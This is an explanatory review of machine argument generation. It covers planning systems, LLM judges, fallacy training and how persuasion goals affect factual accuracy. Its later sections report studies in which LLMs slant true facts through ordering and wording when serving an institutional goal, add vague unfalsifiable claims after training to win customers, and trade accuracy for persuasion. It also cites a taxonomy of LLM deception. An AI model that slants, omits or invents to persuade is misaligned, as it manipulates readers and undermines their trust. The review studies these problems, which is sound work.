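# Automatic argument generation: coherence, factual accuracy, audience adjustment and the risk of manipulation

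## What a machine does when it generates an argument

Automatic argument generation is the use of computers to write text that argues for or against a position. It belongs to computational argumentation, the field that studies how software can find, assess and write arguments. The earliest systems, from the 1990s, gave advice, for instance on which house to buy. Most current systems use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and can argue about almost anything. *Argument and counter-argument generation* (Wang, Cabrio and Villata, 2023) lists writing assistance, legal decision making and replies to online hate speech among the applications.

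### The parts of an argument

Philosophers and the people who build these systems use the word "argument" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it often means a quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion.

Wachsmuth's lecture *Argument Generation* (2022) gives a short example: the EU should allow rescue boats in the Mediterranean because many innocent refugees will die without them. The part before "because" is the conclusion, and the part after it is the premise. The issue is whether to allow the boats, and the stance, the position a text takes on an issue, is in favour.

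The example leaves out the claim that governments ought to prevent deaths when they can, though few readers would notice. Without that claim, the stated premise has no bearing on what the EU should do. The missing claim is an implicit premise, one that the writer leaves for the reader to supply. Logicians call an argument with such a gap an enthymeme, a term that Lander University's *Enthymemes* also applies to arguments with an unstated conclusion. People fill these gaps from their knowledge of the world. A program that assembles arguments needs some substitute for that knowledge, or it will join unrelated statements.

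A counterargument is an argument against another argument. In the lecture's example, the opponent replies that rescue boats may lead to more deaths, because more people will attempt the crossing if they believe that someone will save them. The opponent shares the concern for refugees' lives but uses it to argue against the boats. Another opponent might reject the implicit premise that the duty falls on the EU.

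### What goes in and what comes out

In the basic task, a system takes an issue and a stance and generates an argumentative text, which can be a single sentence or a whole essay. It can also be given a description of the audience and a source of knowledge, such as a database of facts, news articles or older arguments. Wachsmuth's longer text in favour of rescue boats includes a concession to the counterargument that the boats may lead more people to die trying, followed by the reply that nothing justifies endangering innocent lives.

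Argument generation has many variants. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks into one benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and ten of them require a model to generate text. In two of those ten, the model is given an argument and must write a counterargument. In four, it is given a premise and a conclusion and must write the unstated premise that connects them.

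A machine makes three decisions between input and output: which content to select, how to arrange it and how to phrase it. *Argumentation Synthesis following Rhetorical Strategies* (Wachsmuth, Stede and colleagues, 2018) takes these from Aristotle's account of how to prepare a speech. His other two steps, memorising the speech and delivering it, don't apply to written arguments. In the rescue boats example, selection determines whether the text discusses drownings, public spending or the law of the sea. Arrangement determines whether the main objection comes first, last or not at all. Phrasing determines whether the people in the water are called "innocent refugees" or "irregular migrants", a choice that can influence readers as much as a premise does.

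To see whether people work this way, Wachsmuth and colleagues gave 26 experts a pool of 200 ready-made statements and asked them to build short texts on ten topics, relying sometimes on reasoning and sometimes on emotion. Experts who followed the same strategy agreed significantly more about which statements to use, but the order of the statements hardly differed between strategies. In this small study, the persuasive strategy mainly affected what the experts chose to say. The researchers left open how far it affects the wording.

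Every system makes these three decisions, but many do not make them in separate steps. When someone types a one-line request into a chatbot, selection, order and wording emerge together, with no plan to inspect. Other systems produce a plan that can be inspected. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an LLM system whose planner draws up a sequence of subtopics and attaches claims, evidence and a rhetorical function to each. The planner then checks the plan for logical order and a consistent stance before the system starts writing.

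Systems also differ in where their words come from. Composition selects and arranges existing pieces of text, changing them only for grammar and flow, for example by adding a plural ending or a "because". Creation writes new sentences, today usually with an LLM, though the ideas in them may be old. Hybrid systems take some of their content from existing sources and write the rest.

### From planners to language models

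The systems of the 1990s were planners that followed hand-written rules. Carenini's Generator of Evaluative Arguments, which Wang and colleagues describe, compared a profile of a house buyer with a profile of a house, picked out the facts that favoured the match and turned them into a recommendation. Hua and Wang (2018), in *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence*, note that Reed's Rhetorica, from 1999, produced only a plan for a text, not the sentences themselves. These systems took a great deal of labour because people had to build a new knowledge base by hand for each subject.

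Around 2010 researchers turned from databases to existing text. IBM began Project Debater, a system for live debates, in 2012. Programs of this period retrieved relevant sentences from large collections and strung them together, or filled the slots of a template. Wachsmuth shows a template of the form "I am [stance] [issue], because [reason]" producing the sentence "I am pro death penalty, because the death penalty kills people." The sentence is grammatical, but the reason sounds like an argument against the death penalty. Retrieval could also produce unclear text. Wang and colleagues report that people could not understand 50 of the 86 sentences in the output of one debating system from 2015.

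Neural models for argument generation appeared in about 2018. Hua and Wang built a network that learned to write counterarguments from examples instead of rules. The examples came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The system looked up supporting passages in Wikipedia before it wrote. It was still trained for only this one task.

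LLMs removed that restriction. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Wachsmuth's toy version has only two words: after "fish" the next word is "people" with probability 0.8, and after "people" it is "fish" with probability 0.6, so a text that starts with "fish" continues with "people fish" with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An LLM replaces this table with a very large neural network, which takes account of a long stretch of preceding text, adds a word (or part of one), and repeats. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers then train such models further to follow instructions. One general model can therefore write for or against rescue boats, school uniforms or a merger, with no knowledge base or training set for the subject. Templates and specialised pipelines often gave repetitive or unconvincing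 text, according to *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), and letting the model write freely soon became the usual method. The paper also cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which models did well on the separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when the steps ran one after another, because early mistakes carried forward.

### Why a generated argument is hard to judge

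Unlike a translation or a summary, an argument has no original text to be faithful to. A question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, an example from Ajjour and colleagues, has good answers on both sides, and two excellent arguments for the same side may share no premises.

The easiest way to score computer-written text is to compare it with a text that a person wrote, but this can misjudge an argument's stance. The best-known score of this kind, BLEU, measures the share of word sequences in the machine's text, usually up to four words long, that also occur in the human reference, and it penalizes texts that are too short. If the reference is "We should ban the death penalty", the sentence "We should keep the death penalty" matches five of its six words but takes the opposite stance, while "Executions must end" takes the same stance and matches none.

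BLEU was developed for machine translation, where it has some value. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. Most of them reached 0.70, Reiter's minimum for a medium correlation, only when whole translation systems were compared. The correlations were poor for other kinds of generated text. In 2019, a neural system by Hua and colleagues scored 12.0 on BLEU for its counterarguments, against 7.6 for a method that retrieved existing passages. But human raters, using a scale of 1 to 5, scored the neural system lower than the retrieved passages, both for relevance and stance (2.97 against 3.04) and for richness of content (2.93 against 3.68). *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) still listed poor correlation with human judgement among the documented faults of such measures.

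Newer scores compare meanings instead of words, but they can still understate how much models differ. Ajjour and colleagues used one of these, BERTScore, to evaluate counterarguments from several models. Mistral-22b got 0.825 and Phi-3.5-MoE got 0.791. When three annotators rated a sample of the counterarguments from 1 to 5 for how argumentative they were, Mistral-22b averaged 3.49 and Phi-3.5-MoE averaged 2.25. Both models predate 2025, but the weakness is in the score, which put them in the right order and made a wide gap look small.

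Asking people is better, but people disagree. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the one in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports almost the same rate of agreement, 56 per cent, from a study of persuasiveness with 288 participants. An LLM judge matched those participants' majority vote 72 per cent of the time. A majority vote evens out individual differences, which helps explain the higher rate, but the study covered only one topic and one LLM judge.

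*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) is a broader test of LLMs as judges. Twelve open models, mostly of an older generation, chose the better argument in nearly 14,000 pairs that people had already compared. They judged three qualities separately: logical quality (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the text can persuade its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement). The researchers ranked the arguments from these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength such that an argument of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The best model's agreement with the human choices was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where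 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, because only one person had judged each pair and nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

Even if everyone agreed on which text persuades, that text might be unsound. Logicians call a deductive argument valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Few everyday arguments offer that guarantee, so Wachsmuth and colleagues use a looser standard, calling an argument cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* distinguishes logic, which is concerned with how well an argument justifies its conclusion, from rhetoric, which is concerned with its force on an audience. For example, an invented death toll could make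 the case for rescue boats more moving but less sound.

A well-known early example of machine-generated argument is GPT-3's opinion piece on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, which *The Guardian* printed in September 2020 after editors combined eight outputs. In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans found an apparent argument in nine of its seventeen paragraphs and analysed five of them. These took familiar forms, such as arguments from authority, from similarity and from definition. Only one of the five was acceptable, that the AI is a servant of humans because it does only what humans program it to do, and even that would be weak in a debate because humans are able to harm each other. In another, GPT-3 told readers that they need not worry because they had nothing to fear, which uses the conclusion as its own premise. In a third, it cited an unnamed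 "American reader" as its authority. GPT-3 is long out of date and one edited article is a tiny sample, but the piece shows how readily a machine can produce the form of an argument without the substance.

Four questions therefore apply to any generated argument, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. They are whether the argument is coherent, whether it is true as far as anyone can check, whether it suits its audience, and whether it respects readers' judgement or manipulates them. By most definitions, manipulation roughly means deceiving people and getting around their reasoning.

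## Making a generated argument hold together

A text is coherent when its parts fit together and its premises bear on its conclusion. Coherence has three levels. The lowest is flow, where each sentence connects with the one before it through shared words, pronouns and linking words such as "however". The next is consistency, where the whole text stays on topic and keeps its stance. The most demanding is sufficiency, where the premises together give enough reason to accept the conclusion.

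A text can flow well and still drift off its subject, as in "Rescue boats save lives at sea. The sea, however, is getting warmer. Warmer water therefore calls for a tax on fuel." A text can also keep to its subject and its position but support that position poorly, as in "The EU should allow rescue boats, because volunteers crew them and many people admire volunteers." Admiration for the crew is hardly enough reason to adopt a policy.

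### Why predicting words is not enough

A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing texts. For a text of words *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, training raises the product *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × *p*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …, where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. Grammar and word choice affect almost every factor, so training rewards flow throughout the text. A change of stance can depend on a single "not", which is one factor among hundreds, and no factor measures sufficiency separately. A model can therefore get a perfect score for predicting a smoothly worded bad argument in its training text.

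Another handicap, which Hu, Chan and Yin (2023) point to in *AMERICANO*, is that a model that writes from left to right in one pass cannot revise. A person who claimed too much in the first sentence and then found no support for it would tone the claim down, but the model can only continue from what it has written, most likely with something that sounds like support.

Models can still produce sound arguments. To predict a careful argument well, a model has to capture some of its reasoning, and larger models capture more. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior, can reward good reasoning directly, and many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. But consistency and sufficiency take work beyond basic training, which is almost enough to make text flow. Researchers first tried to achieve both qualities by using a plan.

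### A planned counterargument from 2019

*Argument Generation with Retrieval, Planning, and Realization* (Hua, Hu and Wang, 2019) describes CANDELA, a system that writes replies to posts on the ChangeMyView forum. It first searches 120 million short passages from Wikipedia and four news organisations. It ranks the passages by how many key phrases they share with the post, discards those that take the post's side, and collects key phrases from the rest.

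Next it plans the argument one sentence at a time. It scores each key phrase from 0 to 1 for how well it fits after the previous sentence. The top-scoring phrase always goes into the next sentence, along with any others that score above 0.5, and no phrase can be used in more than one sentence. The planner also labels each sentence as content or as filler, meaning a stock phrase or a general statement. A second network then writes the words, using the plan for each sentence as part of its input.

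Three judges rated generated replies to 40 posts on a scale of 1 to 5. They also rated human replies, the unedited text of the best retrieved passage, and the output of a neural network that received the same passages and phrases but had no planner.

| Source of the reply | Grammar | Relevance and opposing stance | Richness of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.23 | 4.39 |
| Retrieved passage | 4.85 | 3.04 | 3.68 |
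| CANDELA | 4.59 | 2.97 | 2.93 |
| Network without a planner | 4.83 | 2.67 | 2.47 |

Planning helped, since CANDELA beat the network without a planner, though not plain retrieval, on both relevance and richness. It scored less than 0.4 points below people on grammar, but about 1.3 below on relevance and 1.5 below on richness. When Hua and colleagues had the judges rank the replies by overall quality, the human reply came first in 76 per cent of cases and CANDELA's in 3 per cent.

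One of CANDELA's failed replies was to a post arguing that the wage gap is not about gender, so CANDELA had to argue that it is. The reply opened with "the wage gap does not have to do with the gender pay gap", which conceded the post's point. Two sentences later it implied that women may well face discrimination, and then it called the issue "a matter of opinion". The reply used the connecting phrases of a rebuttal ("this is not to say", "but that does not mean") without rebutting the post.

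The plan behind this reply was reasonable, with relevant phrases such as "discrimination", "raise the child" and "paid maternity leave". But a list of phrases doesn't show which statement is the conclusion or which ones support it. It can help keep a text on topic, but it does much less to control the stance and almost nothing to ensure that the conclusion has sufficient support. Hua and colleagues attribute the repeated negations to the training data, because people often use "not" when refuting others.

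In *Conclusion-based Counter-Argument Generation*, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2023) observed that people usually attack an argument's conclusion, which is often unstated. They trained a model to generate both that conclusion and a varied set of candidate replies. A ranking step then chose the reply whose stance most opposed the conclusion. In both automatic and human evaluations, the chosen replies were more relevant and more reliably opposed to the conclusion than those of strong earlier methods.

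### Claim, reasons, revision

With LLMs, researchers could split the task into steps without training a model. Americano, by Hu and colleagues, does this with a series of prompts to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given a statement *x* to attack, it generates a claim *c*, the reasoning *r*, a concession *a* to the other side and then the finished text *y*, with each step conditioned on all the earlier ones: *p*(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*r* | *c*, *x*) × *p*(*a* | *r*, *c*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *a*, *r*, *c*, *x*). Each step is a smaller problem than writing *y* directly from *x*.

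The steps run as follows:

1. The model proposes several claims against the statement, then votes repeatedly on which would make the best argument.
2. It writes reasoning for the winning claim. A separate program, trained to recognise whether one text implies another, checks that the reasoning leads to the claim. The LLM then criticises and rewrites the reasoning until it has no more complaints or reaches a limit.
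3. It adds a short concession, under instructions not to weaken the claim.
4. It combines the parts into a draft.
5. One prompt assesses the draft for relevance, logic, coherence and persuasion, and another revises it. If the draft doesn't contradict the original statement, the reviser corrects the stance first.

Three judges read the results for 30 statements from ChangeMyView. They accepted 45 per cent of GPT-3.5's direct answers as valid, high-quality counterarguments, and 53 per cent when the model first wrote an ordinary outline. The figure rose to 92 per cent when the argument was split into claim, reasoning and concession. The final revision lowered it to 87 per cent, apparently because it sometimes added repetition. That drop may be due to chance in such a small sample, and the judges ranked the revised version best overall most often.

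When GPT-4 scored the texts for coherence, it rated the split but unrevised arguments below the direct answers, and only the revised ones above them. Hu and colleagues suggest that ready-made parts are hard to fit together in one attempt, which is plausible. But the human judges had ranked the same unrevised arguments well above the direct answers for being clear, readable and logically consistent. Either one of the two rankings is wrong, or GPT-4 and the judges applied different criteria for coherence.

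A sample output from the method argues for compulsory voting, partly on the grounds that higher turnout would reduce the influence of money in politics. The text flows and keeps its stance, but it doesn't explain why money would matter less in a larger electorate. Parties might simply spend more to reach the additional voters.

### A debate before the essay

People usually plan an argument by going back to change earlier points as they think of objections, rather than working from top to bottom. *Debate-to-Write* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tries to reproduce this with a staged discussion. An LLM first invents a pool of personas, each with a short description and an opinion on the topic. It then selects three that should work well together. Three copies of the model play these personas while a fourth plays a critic. After several rounds, the model condenses the discussion into a plan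 and writes the essay from it.

On one topic, the system argued against making all museums free. A preservationist persona said that entrance fees pay for upkeep, a local representative said that free entry would bring in tourists and crowd out residents, and an education specialist said that people value what they pay for. The critic objected that fees keep some people out. The personas responded by proposing tiered prices, with free or discounted entry for residents, which the essay included. Writing an outline in order leaves no step where the objection could have changed the plan.

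Three judges compared essays on 30 topics. They ranked the debated essay first or joint first for overall quality in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for essays written from an ordinary outline and 37 per cent for direct ones. For persuasiveness, the debated essays led the outline essays by only 52 to 48 per cent. Only GPT-4o, not the human judges, compared the method with Americano. It scored Americano higher, at 4.14 to 3.91, but found the debated essays more relevant. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the essays contained a lot of reasoning but cited little evidence. The museum essay, for instance, describes fees as crucial to museums' finances but gives no figures.

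Both methods improved on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and a stronger model may do much of this planning unprompted. Researchers still include a planning step, though, as in *ARGUS*, from August 2026.

### Training against fallacies

Prompts and plans organise what a model already does, but a model can also be trained to avoid bad arguments by showing it examples of them. A fallacy is an error in reasoning that undermines an argument, as in "I've never had the flu because I take my vitamins every day." This sentence is fluent and sticks to its point but fails on sufficiency alone, so fallacies are useful for studying that level separately.

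Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, first used GPT-4 to detect fallacies in arguments that language models had generated on 100 topics. It found them in 21 per cent of the arguments by ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and, for two small open models from 2023, in 38 per cent of those by Mistral 7B and 55 per cent of those by Llama-2 7B. When the prompt defined fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them, the rates fell to 14, 18 and 21 per cent respectively.

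The researchers wanted models that would not need such a reminder. They took 1,968 short arguments from an existing collection and had ChatGPT write four fallacious versions of each, 7,872 in all, each labelled with one of 13 fallacy types. The types appeared in the same proportions as in a collection of fallacies from the web. The researchers then trained the two small models to prefer the sound version of an argument to a fallacious one.

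Ordinary preference training treats every bad argument alike, so Mouchel and colleagues added a second task in which the model identifies the type of fallacy. Training minimises *L* = *L*(preference) + *λ* × *L*(classification), where *λ* sets the weight of the second task. It penalises mistakes on common fallacies more than mistakes on rare ones.

On 400 test items, Llama-2's fallacy rate fell from 34.5 per cent after basic fine-tuning to 17 per cent after fallacy training, and Mistral's fell from 32.5 to 19.5 per cent. People who compared Llama-2's arguments from before and after the fallacy training preferred the later one in 46 per cent of cases and the earlier one in 23 per cent, and rated the two equal in the rest.

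All of the improvement came from a single type of fallacy, faulty generalisation, which dropped from 27.5 to 7 per cent of Llama-2's arguments. The other types together rose slightly, from 7 to 10 per cent. On 100 topics from a different source, Llama-2's overall fallacy rate started much higher and fell only from 58 to 45 per cent. Faulty generalisations did not fall on these topics (17 per cent before, 18 after), and a standard preference method without the second task did about as well overall, at 44 per cent. The model seems to have learned to avoid one common mistake on familiar kinds of topic, which is useful, but it does not seem to have gained a general ability to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

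GPT-4's counts are also open to question. Annotators were shown its labels and a majority agreed with 95.5 per cent of them, but seeing the labels first may have made them more likely to agree. When the researchers classified 200 arguments themselves, they found irrelevant reasons more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also often applied the label "faulty generalisation" to what they considered false causality. This confusion matters because faulty generalisation accounts for the whole gain.

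### Fluency or reasoning?

These systems are now mostly of historical interest. ArgBench, a 2026 benchmark of 46 tasks by Ajjour and colleagues, gives a wider view of what newer models can do. Of the eleven LLMs tested, GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 0.66 out of 1 for recognising perspectives such as stance, 0.56 for reasoning tasks such as spotting fallacies, and 0.48 for judging an argument's quality. The comparison between skills is rough, because a task with 13 possible answers is harder to score well on than one with two. Still, judging quality was the weakest skill for most of the models, and it improved least with model size.

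Telling a model to think step by step did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4.1's reasoning score from 0.56 to 0.47. An analysis of errors across the models traced them to emotional language and failures to follow instructions, so some of the loss may have little to do with logic.

Annotators rated ArgBench counterarguments by four open models from 1 to 5 on how well they opposed the original argument and how well they argued. Without training on this task, all four models did better at opposing than at arguing. Mistral-22b, the best of them, scored 2.81 for opposing and 2.68 for arguing. After training on the task, it scored 3.49 on both, and the gap nearly disappeared for two of the other models. Relevance was usually the lowest score, so these models had trouble with consistency as well as with reasons. None of the eleven LLMs tested is newer than spring 2025, and the four in the writing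 test are small, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), a newer study, compares fluency with logic in 192 debates among 22 debaters, nine of which were LLM set-ups. In 9,702 comparisons by crowd workers, all nine LLMs ranked above every human. When an automated system scored the logic of the same debates, the order changed sharply. The human debaters became much more competitive, and the LLMs no longer held all of the top nine places.

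For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had LLMs take the written test for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. An examining committee marked the answers and criticized their legal and logical weaknesses.

The remaining faults therefore lie mainly in the reasoning. In 2019, CANDELA's arguments were already nearly as grammatical as people's but far less relevant. Consistency has since improved along with fluency, and a capable LLM seldom argues for the wrong side by accident, as CANDELA did over the wage gap. The faults that remain are harder to notice, because a weak premise in a well-organised essay looks much like a strong one. Neither of these studies measured how often the strongest current models produce such premises, and the rate could be far below the 21 per cent that GPT-4 found for ChatGPT.

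### Can a model judge logic?

Much of this evidence relies on automated judgments. GPT-4 counted the fallacies, and an automated system scored the logic of the debates. If LLM judges overlook faulty reasoning when it is well written, these results may understate the problem.

A trained program can come close to human accuracy on a narrow task. *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation* (2021) tested classifiers that decide whether an argument's premises suffice for its conclusion. The best was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for people on part of the same collection. The researchers reasoned that a model should be able to guess the conclusion from the premises if they suffice, but adding the guessed conclusions made no real difference to the results. High accuracy on one collection doesn't show that a program would work well on other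 kinds of argument.

LLM judges are more flexible but can go wrong in more ways. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists biases from earlier research, including preferences for longer answers, for answers from the judge's own model family, and for eloquent answers over more accurate ones. The last bias is the most damaging here, because it means a judge can mistake an argument that flows well for one that gives enough support for its conclusion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. A judge asked about logic may therefore be scoring something else. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) points out that long texts are even harder to judge, because the judge of a debate speech has to weigh both each argument and the speech as a whole.

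*Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and LLMs rated online comments, some of them fallacious. The LLMs were most lenient towards appeals to nature ("it's natural, so it's good") and to tradition, while people were comparatively lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas. The LLMs had the advantage of being less swayed than people by labels about a comment's source, but they reported high confidence even when rating fallacies, so their confidence doesn't help identify their mistakes.

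For the Polish exam, the researchers gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark the papers that the committee had marked. Its assessments of style and language roughly matched the committee's, but it missed many of the weaknesses in substance that the committee found, and gave higher marks throughout.

Other legal studies disagree about how serious this is. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared LLM judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human average, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The LLM judges were consistent with one another, but this is easily mistaken for accuracy. The correlation may be low partly because nearly all the human ratings were at the top of the scale, leaving little variation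 to correlate with. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had LLMs rate whether passages from a case were sufficient to explain its outcome. Most of them reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, and they often contradicted one another on the same document. The study used only 30 documents, so this is weak evidence.

By contrast, *AppellateGen* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between an LLM judge and four legal experts on the logical reasoning in 50 generated appeal judgments. In *BriefMe* (2025), experts rated assessments of legal arguments on a scale of 1 to 5. The LLM judge's assessments averaged 4.6 for one task and 4.9 for another, and none of the human assessors scored above 4.3. This result is hard to interpret because the judge supplied a written justification with each score, and a fluent justification can win approval for a doubtful score.

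It is not obvious why the correlation is 0.71 in one study and at most 0.33 in another. On the Polish exam, GPT-4o missed the weaknesses even with a correct answer to compare with, so having one is not enough. The spread of quality probably matters, because it is easier to tell terrible reasoning from good reasoning than to rank 50 competent texts. The model matters too. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that write out their reasoning first are less affected by all the tested biases, including the bias towards longer answers. A judge without that step kept the same verdict only 74 per cent of the time when length was the distraction.

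However, an LLM judge that resists a bias may still miss a bad inference, and one that agrees with experts on legal judgments may not agree with them on rescue boats. Ajjour and colleagues left LLM judges out of ArgBench, partly because it seemed odd to have one LLM mark others in a contest between them. It is more practical to have experts mark a sample of the same kind of argument, as the AppellateGen researchers did, and to use the LLM for the rest only if its marks agree with the experts'.

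## Factual accuracy and what happens to it when persuasion is the goal

An argument can flow, keep to its stance and give reasons that would be sufficient if true, and still fail because those reasons are false. Factual accuracy is the degree to which an argument's fact-checkable claims are true. These are claims that someone can test against evidence, such as how many people drowned last year. "No government should let people drown" is a value judgement, so factual accuracy does not apply to it, however much the argument depends on it.

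### Four kinds of factual failure

The made-up examples below show how an argument for rescue boats could go wrong on the facts. A claim-by-claim check, which tests each statement in a text separately against evidence, would catch only some of these failures.

| Failure | Example | Would a claim-by-claim check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The text cites a study that nobody ever carried out | Yes, if the checker looks for the study |
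| Wrong figure | The text gives ten times the recorded number of deaths | Yes, if a reliable record exists |
| True statement that does not support the conclusion | "Volunteers crew the boats" | No |
| True statement chosen to mislead | "Nobody drowned in the month after the boats arrived", when they arrived in midwinter and nobody was attempting the crossing | No |

Automatic checks can catch invented sources and wrong figures because the error lies inside a single statement. Arithmetic is the easiest to check. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data and uses a logic program to check the sums. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

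The remark about volunteers passes the check because it is true, however little it supports the conclusion.

Misleading truths are harder still, because they do seem to support the conclusion. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by LLMs, distinguishes fabrication from omission, which leaves out relevant truths, and from pragmatic distortion, in which true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of a person who has never played chess and truthfully claims never to have lost a game, which leads the listener to a false conclusion about the person's skill.

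Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested how well automatic checks detect text that misleads by reordering true events. They had an LLM retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although every event did happen. FactScore, a method that checks one fact at a time, scored 50.45 at telling the accurate summaries from the reordered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best existing method, in which an LLM judges the whole text at once, scored 64.23. The LLMs tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well judge whole texts better, but they would not help a method such as FactScore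 that ignores the order of events.

An LLM can slant true statements without being told to deceive. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model set-ups, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, on 160 invented decisions, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised the facts once as a neutral helper and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. With a goal, the models still included nearly all the unfavourable facts (98.5 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent as a neutral helper), but they changed the order and wording. Across pairings of each favourable fact with each unfavourable one, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often. The change in wording was equivalent to about one statement in five moving from neutral to favourable language, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes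 "just $8,900".

All 12 set-ups shifted their wording towards the goal, though the two GPT models slanted their summaries least overall. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably prevented the slant. A text can therefore pass a claim-by-claim check in full and still mislead readers.

Vague claims can also get past fact-checking. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) compares sales pitches a model wrote before and after it was trained to compete for customers. In one example, the earlier pitch made no claims about the product's materials, while the later one mentioned "high-quality materials". That phrase is too vague to be proven false, but it may raise buyers' expectations.

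### How to check 466,769 claims

Much of the evidence on how persuasion affects accuracy comes from one large project. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated a political opinion from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it by text with one of 19 LLMs, over two to ten turns, and rated it again. The 707 opinions were balanced between left and right.

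The LLM's instructions gave it a stance to argue for and one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The strategies included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and supplying plenty of facts and evidence (the "information" prompt). A basic prompt only told the LLM to be as persuasive as it could. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion afterwards between people who had such a conversation and a control group who did not.

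The researchers checked the models' claims in two steps. First, GPT-4o extracted every fact-checkable claim from the LLMs' messages, which yielded 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Then a version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation is its claim density, which the study calls information density.

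Two professional fact-checkers then checked 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings correlated with the search model's at 0.84.

These high correlations do not show that the percentages are exactly right, because a correlation would stay the same if the machine scored every message ten points too high. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from no claims to ten and from wholly inaccurate to wholly accurate, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. All 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two conditions than for measuring the exact share of true claims in either.

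Across all the models and conditions, the average score was 77 out of 100 and 81 per cent of claims counted as accurate, but accuracy varied widely.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between a strategy's claim density and its persuasiveness, though with so few strategies the uncertainty is large, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all experimental conditions, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect.

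The figure of 0.30 is an association. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, but a prompt that asks for facts may also change the length and tone of the replies, so the claims may not account for the whole effect. A later study by the same group, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), examined length and claims together and found that persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

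The other factors in the 2025 experiments had mixed effects:

- **Size:** a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model went with 1.59 points more persuasion.
- **Personalisation:** giving the LLM data about the participant added 0.43 points.
- **Conversation:** talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message from it, which had an effect of 6.1 points. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

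The information prompt had a cost in accuracy, which was largest for the most persuasive models.

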